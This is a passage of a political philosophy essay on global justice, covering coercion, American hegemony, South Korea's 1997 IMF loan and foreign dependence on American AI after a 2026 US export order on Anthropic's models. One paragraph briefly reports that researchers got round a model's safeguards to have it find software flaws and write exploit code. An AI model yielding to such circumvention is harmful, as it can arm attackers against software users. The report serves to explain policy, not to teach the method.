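Neither kind of coercion requires a threat. A thief who empties your account while you sleep coerces you in Valentini's sense, because you can do much less without the money. A woman who locks the front door without knowing that her flatmate has lost her keys does not coerce her, since she could not have foreseen the result. Eating the last biscuit is not coercion either, because the loss to others is trivial.

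Her standard of comparison also avoids the circularity in Blake's account, because she asks only what would have happened otherwise. On her account, imprisoning a guilty man coerces him even if he deserves it, and the state has to justify keeping him there.

Valentini needs the idea of systemic coercion to explain cases like that of a worker with no savings who takes a badly paid job. The employer's offer adds to his options rather than reducing them. But property law and the labour market force him to accept some offer like it, and those rules last only because many people comply with them. Valentini holds these people responsible for the result. Those who cannot avoid taking part must do what they reasonably can to put things right, and they are not to blame if they do.

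Customs may also keep black people out of good schools and jobs in a country with no racist laws. Nobody in particular imposes this on them. The state did not create the problem, but it may be the only body able to solve it. Valentini accuses her opponents of "a fetishism of state coercion", because they treat the state as the source of all problems of justice when it is often part of the solution.

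Valentini thinks we should judge the WTO as a system, not as an agent that invites Malawi to join. An invitation looks harmless because it adds an option, and Malawi does better inside than outside. But Malawi would do badly outside because nearly everyone else has adopted WTO terms, just as a person may have to learn the language in which all her neighbours do business. Under different trade rules, or no central rules, at least some people would probably be freer than they are now. The system therefore coerces them, even though nobody threatens them.

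She finds the same pattern in farm subsidies and tax competition. American and European subsidies force poor farmers to sell at low prices. Governments each cut taxes on capital to keep investors from leaving, until many cannot pay for decent schools. This can happen without any government intending it, and no government can easily stop it alone.

Valentini's test for systemic coercion is easy to meet, because almost any set of rules leaves somebody less free than some alternative would. She accepts that a democracy coerces a man who would otherwise be its dictator, and replies that he is owed a justification, which is easy to give. So, as she acknowledges, finding systemic coercion all over the world shows only that we may ask whether trade rules are just, not that they are unjust. The remedies she mentions are fairer bargaining at the WTO, limits on subsidies and cooperation on tax, not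 a world state that applies the difference principle.

Valentini has another argument for caring about the gap between countries, and it is more persuasive than the definition. People who have much less than others are open to domination by them, even if they have enough to live on. In the cotton dispute, Brazil could make the United States pay because the United States had something to lose from Brazilian retaliation. Malawi could not have done so with the same legal case. In the earlier example, a gap of 1,000 units to 13 would matter partly because it would determine who wrote the next set of rules.

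### A guaranteed minimum

Nicole Hassoun, a philosopher who also works on global health, agrees that coercion creates duties but thinks these duties stop well short of equality. *A Brief for Pluralism* sets out her argument in three steps:

1. Those who rule by coercion must be legitimate, meaning that it must be morally permissible for them to use force.
2. They can be legitimate only if the people they rule have basic capacities to reason and plan.
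3. Not everyone will have these capacities unless the rulers make sure of it.

It follows that rulers must guarantee the capacities to everyone they coerce. These capacities are fairly modest: a person must be able to work out how to get what she wants, make some significant plans and carry out at least a few of them. This takes food and water, and usually shelter, schooling and health care. Someone who spends every hour looking for food has no time to plan. What rulers have to provide depends on the place and the person. For example, people need winter heating in Finland but not in Costa Rica, and rulers need not provide what a person's family already provides.

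In the second and most important step, Hassoun argues that if people have a right to freedom, they must at least be able to decide whether to consent to the rules that bind them, protest or refuse to comply. A person too hungry or too badly educated to do any of these is at her rulers' mercy.

Hassoun's argument handles Sangiovanni's objection that coercion doesn't help explain who should get what better than Blake's does. In it, the person who receives the food is the one being coerced, and she needs the food to be able to respond to the people who rule her.

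The minimum requires much the same help as a humanitarian duty, but the consequences differ if nobody meets it. A ruler that ignores a starving woman fails to help her, as a rich stranger might, but it also loses the right to keep enforcing its rules against her. Hassoun applies this idea to international institutions as well as to states, though anyone who shares Risse's doubts will ask whether the WTO rules over people at all.

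Her argument requires that people be able to object, but not that anyone take their objections into account. Suppose Malawians all have enough to eat and good schools, and they unanimously reject the cheapest scoring formula. Their rulers have still done their duty by this test, because Malawians have the capacities the argument requires and used them to reject the formula. Inclusion demands more here, because it requires the rule-maker to consider the objection.

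### A rule-setter over states

If Malawi has to adopt the AI state's scoring formula and police watchlist to keep its banks and clinics running, its own parliament and police still carry out the rules. This resembles the WTO, whose rules also reach people through their governments, but each of Nagel's reasons for treating the WTO as he does is weaker in Malawi's case.

The WTO acts for states and makes general rules for them, whereas the AI state's formula grades the farmer by name. Malawi has a formal veto over new WTO agreements, but it has no say in the formula and can only accept or reject it. India could also limit the effect of the patent rules with a provision of its own, but a bank clerk in Lilongwe cannot change a score of 412. Risse can point out that a Malawian officer still makes the arrest. But if the watchlist leaves the officer nothing to decide, his role is closer to that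 of the landlord's bailiff, who carries out orders, than to that of India's parliament, which had some choice in how to apply the rules.

The AI state still has no formal sovereignty over Malawi, and whether it has sovereign power in practice depends on Malawi's alternatives. If Malawi could switch to another supplier for a few million dollars, the demand is a hard bargain and Nagel's account of trade bodies applies. If switching would close the clinics for a year, Malawi is closer to occupied Japan, whose government could not withdraw either, and Nagel accepts that an occupying power owes justice. He could still say that General MacArthur claimed authority over Japan, while the AI state claims none over Malawi. But that would again let a ruler reduce its duties by not claiming authority, and here the AI state could leave Malawian judges to tell the farmer that she ought to obey.

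Valentini says that interactional coercion calls for statist principles, mainly respect and non-interference between states, while systemic coercion calls for socioeconomic justice. This distinction creates a difficulty when a single state dictates the rules, because we can trace them to one agent and they start to look interactional. It would be strange if a state could avoid questions of socioeconomic justice by taking control of the whole system. Valentini can avoid this result because she allows the same policy to count as both kinds of coercion. The AI state interferes with Malawi when it dictates the formula, and the formula then becomes part of a system that banks in many countries uphold.

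Looking at it both ways also shows two remedies. The AI state could let Malawi write its own formula, or keep control of the formula and make it fair. Malawians might well prefer to write their own, even if it predicted repayment less accurately.

While the AI state keeps control, the farmer has some claims whether or not Malawi could leave. Inclusion forbids the formula that takes 3 units from her to save a foreigner 1. If dictating to her government counts as coercing her, Hassoun's argument implies that the AI state may not keep enforcing its rules against her when a low score leaves her without seed or food and nobody else helps. Neither claim entitles her to the interest rate that the farmer in the AI state pays.

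A claim to that rate is easier to defend than a claim to equal income. The AI state does not run Malawi's schools or tax its landowners, so it is hard to hold it responsible for the whole gap between 13 units and 1,000. But it does score both farmers for credit, which puts them in the position of the two pupils who could complain about their different marks because they had the same teacher. Inflation in Malawi or the cost of making small loans may explain part of the difference in rates. If the formula also lowers the farmer's score because she is Malawian, she can object to that part of the rate as unequal treatment without showing that the AI state governs the rest of her life. Nagel would not accept a duty of equality that covered only credit, since he thinks such duties arise only under a sovereign. But even if the AI state sets nothing except the two women's credit terms, they can compare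 those terms because the same body set both.

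## The United States as a dominant power since 1945

The United States has never claimed to govern South Korea or Egypt, so on Nagel's account it owes their people only what it owes all foreigners. Yet since 1945 American decisions about loans, weapons and wars have sometimes affected people in such countries more than anything their own parliaments did.

Richard W. Miller, a philosopher at Cornell, argues in *Globalizing Justice* (2010) that American power creates large duties. When he wrote, the United States accounted for about a quarter of the world's output and about 45 percent of its military spending, according to figures from his book cited in *Human Rights and Global Justice* (Nwaneri 2017). Miller calls the United States an empire, though he does not mean that it rules other countries as Britain once ruled India.

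### Duties that come from using power

Miller starts from the idea that we can respect people equally without being equally concerned about them. A mother who spends more on her own son than on a stranger's son does not imply that the stranger's son matters less. Buckinx explains in *Exploitation and global poverty* (2011) that Miller thinks citizens may similarly favour one another, because they loyally support the same political institutions and deserve something in return. Trade alone does not give foreigners a comparable claim, since people traded across Bronze Age Europe without acquiring extensive duties to their trading partners. Miller thinks we acquire demanding duties to foreigners when we take advantage of their weakness or carelessly harm them.

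Other countries often have to adjust to the United States even when it threatens nobody. Much of world trade takes place in dollars, for example, so when the American central bank raises interest rates to control inflation at home, credit can become scarce in countries that had no part in the decision. The United States can also threaten to block a loan or restrict trade, and it can go to war or arm others to fight. Miller examines how the United States has used this power in each country and derives a different duty from each use.

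One use of American power is to decide how a poor country will develop. In the 1980s and 1990s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, made many loans conditional on "structural adjustment", meaning freer markets and lower public spending. The United States has more votes than any other country in both bodies. Miller has in mind countries where farmers used to sell to a public marketing board, shoppers bought subsidised food and tariffs protected local firms. Malawi, which had such a board, took its first structural adjustment loan from the World Bank in 1981 and opened the trade in smallholders' crops to private dealers in 1987.

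In Miller's view, outsiders may impose a change like this only on terms that the people affected could willingly support, and nobody would willingly support terms that left them hungry. The United States therefore has a duty to see that people's basic needs are met under the policies it has pressed on them. Their own government shares the responsibility, because it should resist destructive conditions and spend the loans well.

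The United States has also kept repressive governments in power. Its military sales to Saudi Arabia in the second half of the twentieth century exceeded 115 billion dollars, according to figures in Nwaneri. If a regime would have fallen without foreign weapons, the supplier has helped deprive the regime's people of a better government. Miller thinks the United States owes these people more than help in meeting their basic needs. In a review of *Globalizing Justice* (2011), de Bres quotes Miller as saying that it must "promote a simulacrum of life" under a responsible government, which would have tried to make its people prosperous.

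The United States owes repair to the countries where it has fought. In *Global Institutional Reform and Global Social Movements*, Miller (2006) describes how American aircraft in the Gulf War of 1991 destroyed power stations that Iraq's water supply and sewage treatment depended on. One of the planners told a reporter that Americans would be happy to help with rebuilding once Iraqis got rid of Saddam Hussein. If Miller is right, the United States already owed that help, whether or not Iraqis removed him.

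Other rich countries have similar duties. They should use what they gain from badly paid factory labour abroad to help workers escape it, and they should not exploit poor countries' desperation in trade talks. Miller estimates that meeting all these duties would probably take more than $400 billion in foreign aid.

### Why Miller stops short of equality

Even if the United States had paid all of this, an Egyptian might still earn a tenth of what an American earns. Miller does not think the remaining gap would be unjust in itself. He denies that a single worldwide standard determines how much people should have. *Miller, Richard* (Navin 2011) reports his view that principles of distribution suited to domestic society should not be extended to the world. Miller calls his position "quasi-cosmopolitan" because it holds that everyone has equal value but does not require equal concern for everyone.

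De Bres objects that this makes the claims of the poor depend too heavily on history. Suppose two countries are equally poor, and the United States has steered the economy of one for thirty years and ignored the other. On Miller's account, the United States owes a great deal to the first and only limited help to the second, although people in both have the same needs. De Bres thinks beneficence alone requires much more than Miller allows. She may well be right, but that would add a duty to the ignored country without reducing what the United States owes the other.

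She also notes that Miller has little to say about countries that are not poor. When the European Union keeps out New Zealand's farm goods, it may treat New Zealanders unfairly, but it does not exploit desperate people. South Korea's experience in 1997 makes this objection harder to dismiss, because Korea was fairly rich and had almost no bargaining power.

### South Korea's loan of 1997

Korea had joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, in 1996. Its banks had borrowed heavily in foreign currency, and much of the debt was due within a year. When foreign lenders stopped renewing these loans in the autumn of 1997, the central bank used its dollars to keep Korean banks afloat. Its usable reserves fell from about $22 billion at the end of October to about $7 billion a month later.

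On 4 December the IMF approved a loan of about 21 billion dollars. This was more than nineteen times Korea's quota, or subscription to the Fund, while the normal limit was three times a member's quota. The IMF would pay the money in instalments, and the later ones would depend on Korea meeting performance targets. Promises from other lenders, including the United States and Japan, brought the package to 57 billion dollars.

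Korea agreed to raise interest rates, close failing merchant banks, make it easier for firms to lay off workers and let foreigners buy more of its companies. Overnight interest rates rose from about 12 percent to more than 25 percent within weeks. The limit on foreigners' combined holdings in a listed company rose from 26 percent to 55 percent by the end of December, and the government abolished it for most companies the following May.

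South Koreans were about to elect a president, and the IMF wanted the main candidates to endorse the loan's terms before it lent. Kim Dae Jung had called the deal a "national humiliation", according to a critical account that the economist Gary Dymski co-wrote. But he promised in writing to honour it, and he won the election two weeks later.

The United States put up little of the money for the loan to Korea but had considerable influence. A senior Treasury official flew to Seoul during the talks, and American negotiators had been asking for better access to Korea's financial markets for years. The loan did not calm foreign lenders at first. By mid-December governments and bankers feared that Korea was about to collapse, and senior Treasury figures were talking privately to bankers, according to Euromoney's *Background to the negotiations*. On Christmas Eve the IMF and rich governments agreed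 to bring forward $10 billion. Foreign banks began to extend their loans, and Korea promised to open its markets faster.

In its letter to the IMF of 2 May 1998, the Korean government still expected the economy to shrink by only 1 percent that year. It shrank by about 5 percent, and unemployment rose from about 2 percent before the crisis to over 8 percent in early 1999. Koreans joked that IMF stood for "I Am Fired". The economy then recovered quickly, growing by about 11 percent in 1999, and Korea finished repaying the IMF in August 2001, nearly three years early.

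Economists disagree about whether such high interest rates were needed to stop the currency's fall or mainly bankrupted firms that could have survived. The ownership rule is easier to criticize. A lender may set conditions that help it get its money back, but letting foreigners buy Korean companies was only loosely connected to repayment. If Washington used the emergency to win a concession it had failed to win in ordinary trade talks, it took advantage of Korea's weakness, which is what Miller condemns.

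But his remedy, a duty to meet basic needs, would have required almost nothing of the United States, because most Koreans who lost their jobs did not go without food or medicine for long. A better remedy would require a state that exploits an emergency to return its gains and compensate for the losses that the extra conditions caused. Those losses may have been small, since some Korean reformers wanted foreign shareholders to discipline the country's conglomerates.

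### Who was responsible for Koreans?

A defender of the political conception can accept all this and still say that Korea's own government was responsible for how Koreans fared. The government even presented the conditions as its own plans, in letters to the head of the IMF. The *Korea Letter of Intent* of 24 December 1997 described restoring market confidence as an urgent task that Korea faced. IMF staff had negotiated the contents, so the plans were only partly Korea's own. But the government was partly responsible for the crisis, because Korean officials had let the banks take on the debt and had spent most of the reserves.

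In December 1997 Korea had very little choice about borrowing. A default would have cut off the credit that paid for its imports, including nearly all its oil. Japan had proposed a separate Asian fund in September, but the United States and the IMF opposed it and the plan collapsed. In November Korea's finance minister asked Japan for a direct loan, and Japan sent him to the IMF. According to a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, conditions on aid worked better in the 1990s because rich countries acted as a cartel, so borrowers had no other lenders. If so, the other members of the cartel share whatever duties the United States has.

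Malaysia, in the same regional crisis, refused to borrow from the IMF and in September 1998 restricted the movement of money out of the country. It could do so because its banks and firms owed much less short-term debt to foreigners. Malaysia therefore had a real choice under the same American power that left Korea with almost none.

Korea had much more freedom over how to divide the losses. Kim's government extended unemployment insurance to small firms, and in 1999 parliament passed a law guaranteeing poor households a minimum income. Neither Washington nor the IMF decided how much better-off Koreans should pay to support workers who had lost their jobs. Once Korea had repaid the loan, the IMF lost most of its leverage over the country. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) Proposed Quota Increase* lists the Fund's lack of leverage over members that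 do not borrow as a weakness.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that Americans owed Koreans equality, because American influence, though strong for a few years, did not displace the Korean government or control most of what determined people's shares. It is a weaker defence of what the United States did. A state that imposes conditions on a desperate borrower is answerable for those conditions, even if the borrower's government is still responsible for its own people.

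Malawi had less room than Korea to set its own policies. It took one adjustment loan after another from 1981 until well into the 1990s, and foreign donors paid for much of its public investment. Because its government needed new money every year, it could not wait for the lenders to leave. The longer such dependence lasts, and the more of the budget it covers, the less plausible it is that the country's own government is in charge.

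### Judging a hegemon as a government

In *American Hegemony*, the international lawyer Lea Brilmayer (1994) asks what could justify a hegemon's having so much power. She treats hegemony as a form of international government and argues that liberals should judge it as they judge governments at home. Liberals usually say that a government needs the consent of the people it governs, so she asks whether a hegemon could have that consent and distinguishes three forms it might take.

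Contemporaneous consent is agreement given at the time. Korea gave it in December 1997, but its government was about to run out of dollars and could hardly refuse.

A country can also consent in advance. When it joins the IMF, it accepts that the Fund may protect the money it lends. Korea joined in 1955, but it is a stretch to say that by joining it agreed to let foreigners own most of a Korean bank.

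Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if someone asked them. Brilmayer connects it with public goods, benefits such as safe shipping lanes that reach even people who do not pay. An emergency lender is arguably another public good. Koreans thinking calmly in a good year would probably have wanted one, and would have accepted conditions that got the lender its money back. They would have had less reason to accept conditions designed for American investors.

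Brilmayer's fourth justification does not depend on consent. A hegemon may sometimes intervene to protect basic human rights, and she thinks that under each of the four justifications it sometimes must. Malawi is a mild example of such intervention. In 1992 the United States, Britain and other donors suspended most aid to Hastings Banda's dictatorship because of its human rights record. Banda called a referendum, Malawians voted in 1993 to allow more than one party, and he lost the election a year later. The donors used the same financial dependence that had let lenders reshape the crop trade, but this time it helped Malawians get a vote.

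Opinio Juris' *Hegemony and Legitimacy and China, Five Remarks* (2010) rejects consent as the test, arguing that a power that needed its allies' agreement would not be a hegemon. Allies accept American leadership because it mostly serves their interests and lets them spend less on defence. The political scientist John Ikenberry gives consent a larger role. As The Nation's *Soft Sells* summarises him, an empire imposes its will, whereas a hegemon like the United States builds an order based on rules and entices other states to join. Both descriptions fit Norway's membership of NATO better than South Korea's position in December 1997.

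Even if a hegemon is a kind of government, Brilmayer's approach does not settle whether it owes foreigners the equality that governments owe citizens. She draws on Rawls but also on Robert Nozick, who thought that even a state may not tax the rich to make incomes more equal. Hypothetical consent does not settle the question either, because what people would accept depends on the alternative they have in mind. Suppose each Malawian would have 11 units a year in a world without the hegemon, 13 under its present policies and 40 if it shared its gains. Malawians would accept 13 if they compared it with a world without the hegemon, but would hold out for 40 if they compared it with what the hegemon could do instead.

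Nagel's case for equality within a state also needed the second comparison, which was easier to defend there because a state makes the laws that divide income among its members. A hegemon that keeps the sea lanes open may have no such control over incomes in Malawi. Consent can therefore help show whether a hegemon may use its power, but we need another argument to show that it must share its wealth.

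### Power held in reserve

Miller's list of the ways the United States has influence omits what Buckinx calls virtual power. A government may do what Washington wants without being threatened, because the two happen to agree. But if Washington could easily have forced it to comply, the lack of threats does not show that it was free. Malawi's health ministry, for example, might renew its contract with the AI supplier every year and never find out what would happen if it refused.

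Miklosi takes his account of collective agents from Pettit, who also holds that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A slave with a kind master still depends on the master's mood. On this view, a dominant party has a duty to accept limits on what it can do to others, even before it uses its power.

Predictable behaviour is not enough to meet this duty. Nwaneri gives the example of a country that forbids women to drive or to contest the ban. A woman there knows what will happen if she drives, but that does not make her freer. Similarly, a supplier that published its reasons for cutting off clinics would make planning easier for Malawi, but it would still dominate the country if nobody could challenge its decisions. Malawi would be safer with a long notice period, an independent arbitrator and a copy of the software that it could run itself.

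Miller does not want the United States to give up its dominance all at once, because he fears that this would lead to violence and instability and that China would become a hegemon no better than the United States. He also expects the strongest states to take over or ignore any new global institution, so he relies on social movements to restrain them. Buckinx finds this puzzling. She argues that we would not keep racist policies for fear of what might follow, and that countries could design institutions that prevent any state from dominating the rest.

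Miller's fear is reasonable for a military power whose allies have let their own armies shrink, but it is a much weaker excuse for a dominant supplier. If the AI state helped Malawi keep a second system ready, the clinics would be less likely to close in a crisis.

### What a dominant supplier would owe

Suppose the supplier threatens to switch off Malawi's clinic software unless the government closes its public maize board, which competes with one of the supplier's own companies. The government gives in, and each farmer's income falls from 13 units to 9, below the minimum of 10. A duty to meet basic needs would require the supplier to give each farmer 1 unit if Malawi could not. But no farmer would willingly have agreed to lose 4 units, so Miller's test of willing support seems to require the supplier to restore all 4. The supplier should also give up any further profit it made from the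 threat.

The farmers are then back at 13 units, while citizens of the supplier's country have 1,000. The argument from the threat does not require the supplier to raise them to 40. The supplier's debt depends on what it did to the farmers and what it gained, and the farmers would have the same complaint even if they were richer than the supplier's citizens. The debt ends once the supplier has paid it, as a former colonial ruler's would, whereas a claim to equality would continue.

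Under Miller's account, a supplier would owe Malawians little beyond humanitarian help if it sold its software at an ordinary price, accepted limits on its power to cut customers off, and never used their dependence against them.

However, one of Miller's reasons for favouring compatriots would weaken if the supplier kept adding conditions. As Hoover explains in a *Book Review* (2010) of *Globalizing Justice*, Miller thinks we have a greater responsibility for our own country's poor partly because our shared institutions do more to cause their poverty and can do more to relieve it. If the supplier's terms came to determine what Malawian farmers could grow, borrow and sell, the supplier's citizens might have as much influence over poverty in Malawi as over poverty at home. They would still owe one another something for their loyalty to the same institutions, but they could no longer blame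 poverty in Malawi mainly on other people's institutions.

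## Foreign dependence on American AI in 2025 and 2026

The United States comes closer than any other country to dominating the supply of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and all three are American or belong to an American company. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe.

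The United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI cited in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. In its 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI put the American share at about three quarters and the Chinese share at about 15 percent. The European Union gets more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside.

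These figures show who could withhold AI, but not how much people's lives depend on it. The Guardian reported in 2025 that British civil servants use a set of tools called Humphrey, which runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the tools sorts the public's replies to government consultations. In the same year Estonia began giving ChatGPT accounts to pupils in its upper secondary schools. Both governments chose the products themselves, and their own officials and teachers, rather than anyone in Washington, decide what to do with the output. If Humphrey missorts letters objecting to a bypass, the people who wrote them can complain to a British minister, who can have someone read the letters or buy a different tool.

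### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government would examine the most advanced AI models for up to a month before their release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), and the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to defend software against attack. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

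On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

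Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, having found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order kept the technique from British hospitals but left it available to anyone with access to Kimi. The government may have had another motive, since Trump had earlier called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Fortune (2026) described foreign customers as collateral damage in a dispute between the administration and an American firm.

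On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company was still discussing with the government how to widen access to Mythos, including for foreign partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls, requiring Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on procedures for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

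The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI understood what the government wanted and complied. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The general launch had to wait until the government approved it in July. The administration finished its framework for such releases in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

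### What foreign governments could do about it

The practical damage abroad was small. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, but it had been on sale for three days, too short a time for any hospital to come to rely on it. What alarmed politicians was what such an order would do to a service that people did rely on. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure that France does not control. Public agencies, banks and telecoms companies in India faced the same risk, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026).

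Officials had few ways to respond. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Britain and the EU lobbied Washington for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed tripling Europe's data centre capacity over five to seven years, as part of a package worth an estimated €422 billion, but had not decided who would pay.

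Researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own models. Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European effort like the one that produced a rival to Boeing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable. He would rather secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with threats over trade, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. His plan is cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the US government, so the promise of access would have to come from that government.

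The EU still governs its own market. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. American companies have to comply or leave. But although the EU can order a model off its market, it cannot require a company to offer one there.

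Chinese models offer another way to avoid depending on American AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. A ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the American framework leaves out open models, so it does not cover Chinese ones such as Kimi K3.

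A country still needs computers to run published models, and it may not get the next version. Matthias Hein, a researcher in Tübingen, warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing them. France could run Kimi, which is somewhat worse than the leading American models, on machines it already has. Malawi would have to rent most of the computing power from abroad, and its market is too small for the threat of a fine to matter, so it has very little choice.

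### Does the United States rule foreign users?

On Nagel's account, Americans would owe foreign users equality only if the US government claimed sovereign authority over those users. The order of 12 June was addressed to an American company and imposed no duty on anyone in Paris or Delhi, so it resembled the consulate's decision to turn down the farmer's nephew.

American export law does place some obligations on foreigners, however. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the notice that ended the controls, under which companies no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". An in-country transfer can take place between two foreigners in a foreign country. The United States punishes people abroad who break such rules. In 2017 the Chinese company ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to pay penalties of up to 1.19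 billion dollars in a case over its shipments of American equipment to Iran. Because a guilty plea implies wrongdoing, the case amounts to a claim of authority over foreigners outside American territory. But the claim covers only what they do with American goods, and the United States does not ask them to uphold its institutions for life.

The filter that Anthropic added to Fable affects individuals more directly. The company developed it with the US government and admits that it blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. A programmer in Lyon who asks Fable to check her code may therefore find that her request has gone to an older model instead. No French official had any part in this. It is a very small case of rule by software across a border, and she can still check the code herself or use another company's model.

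Whether the June order coerced anyone abroad depends on the definition of coercion. The government could have foreseen and avoided the loss of the model, so the order meets Valentini's test if that loss was more than trivial. Under Blake's test, the order coerced foreign users only if Americans already owed them the model. David Miller would call it prevention rather than coercion, since those users could turn to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors. All three could agree that suddenly losing access to every American model would be far more serious. The US government did not threaten that or use the June order to demand anything from foreign governments, so it was acting as a dominant supplier but not yet setting rules for other states.

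On Nagel's account, a foreign engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office may have had the strongest complaint. The government barred her from using her employer's product because of her nationality. Since she pays American taxes and lives under American law, it would have to show her that nationality was a good enough guide to the risk. On the same account, it owed no such explanation to a hospital in Leeds, though the hospital had also done nothing to cause the risk.

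A hospital can still complain that a foreign government can switch off something the hospital needs without giving notice, reasons or a right of appeal. The June order gave none of these. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a broader shift in which decisions about who may use advanced models are quietly being moved out of open politics. The hospital needs the same safeguards against its supplier that Malawi's clinics would need, but it doesn't need a share of American income.

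### AI as part of the basic structure

Foreigners might have a larger claim if AI systems belonged to the institutions that justice regulates. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that some of them do. He starts from Rawls's basic structure and observes that its institutions consist of people and technology working together. A parole board that follows a risk score is a different institution from one that relies on its members' judgement, because the score changes whom they release. Similar systems help decide who gets welfare payments, public housing and loans.

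Gabriel finds two reasons in Rawls for applying principles of justice to an institution, and thinks both now apply to AI systems. The first is that a long series of private deals can make conditions unfair, as in the village where three families ended up with nearly all the land, so some institutions must keep conditions fair. Welfare offices and lenders help do this, and they increasingly use AI. The second reason is that an institution has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances.

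Credit scoring illustrates both. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who says that labelling a borrower as risky and charging her more makes her more likely to default. Suppose a farmer borrows 10 units for seed and will have 12 units from the harvest to repay the loan. At 10 percent interest she owes 11 and can pay. If the system labels her a bad risk and the bank charges 40 percent, she owes 14 and defaults. The default will worsen her next score, even though the first score caused it by raising her interest rate.

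Gabriel therefore concludes that public institutions cannot justify such a system on the grounds that it profits its owner. Developers should test it beforehand and explain in plain language how it performs. The system must respect basic liberties, which may now include privacy. It should help to correct the disadvantages people are born with, and any inequalities it produces should benefit the worst off.

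This argument concerns justice among the citizens of one society, and Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, classify Gabriel's essay as a work on domestic justice. But the argument also applies to foreign technology. If a Malawian bank uses an American model to score farmers for loans, the model becomes part of Malawi's basic structure, wherever its servers are. Malawi's government should then ensure the bank treats Malawian farmers fairly in relation to one another. The interest rates American farmers pay are irrelevant to this duty, just as a German lock on a British prison gives the prisoners no claim on Germany.

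The comparison with a lock fails if the supplier decides who goes free. A bank that buys a general-purpose model now normally writes the instructions and sets the loan cutoff itself, but it cannot easily correct everything the model learned in training. If a popular model underrates farmers who have never had a bank account, every lender that relies on it may turn down the same people, and a farmer will gain nothing by applying to another of them. The supplier then has a pervasive effect on her life, and Gabriel's second reason is not limited to effects within a country's borders. Like Abizadeh's similar test, it does not specify how large the effect must be. Today's suppliers probably fall well short of any plausible threshold, because most foreign lenders, courts and welfare offices could still do without them.

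### Sangiovanni's theory of reciprocity

Cooperation gives foreigners more to point to, since American AI depends on people who work abroad. The best-known attempt to base equality among citizens on cooperation is Sangiovanni's *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), and he uses it to defend a limit at the border. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make and carry out a plan of life, people need protection from attack and a stable system of property and contract law.
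2. A state provides these goods, but it can do so only because its citizens and residents pay taxes, take part in public life and keep the law from day to day.
3. People who benefit from what others contribute owe them a fair return.
4. What anyone's talents earn depends on these shared goods, so being born talented or rich does not by itself entitle a person to a larger share of what everyone helped to produce.
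5. Foreigners do not sustain our state in this way, so we do not owe them the same return.

A surgeon might earn 200 units a year in a country where courts enforce her bills and nobody robs her clinic, but only 10 where there was no law. The other 190 depend partly on a cleaner she has never met, who pays tax and doesn't steal the clinic's drugs. When the cleaner asks for a fairer share, she is therefore asking for a return on her own contribution. This also explains why the rich citizens in Sangiovanni's story of the disabled police force still had to pay their taxes. Other people were still obeying the law, and the rich were still benefiting from it.

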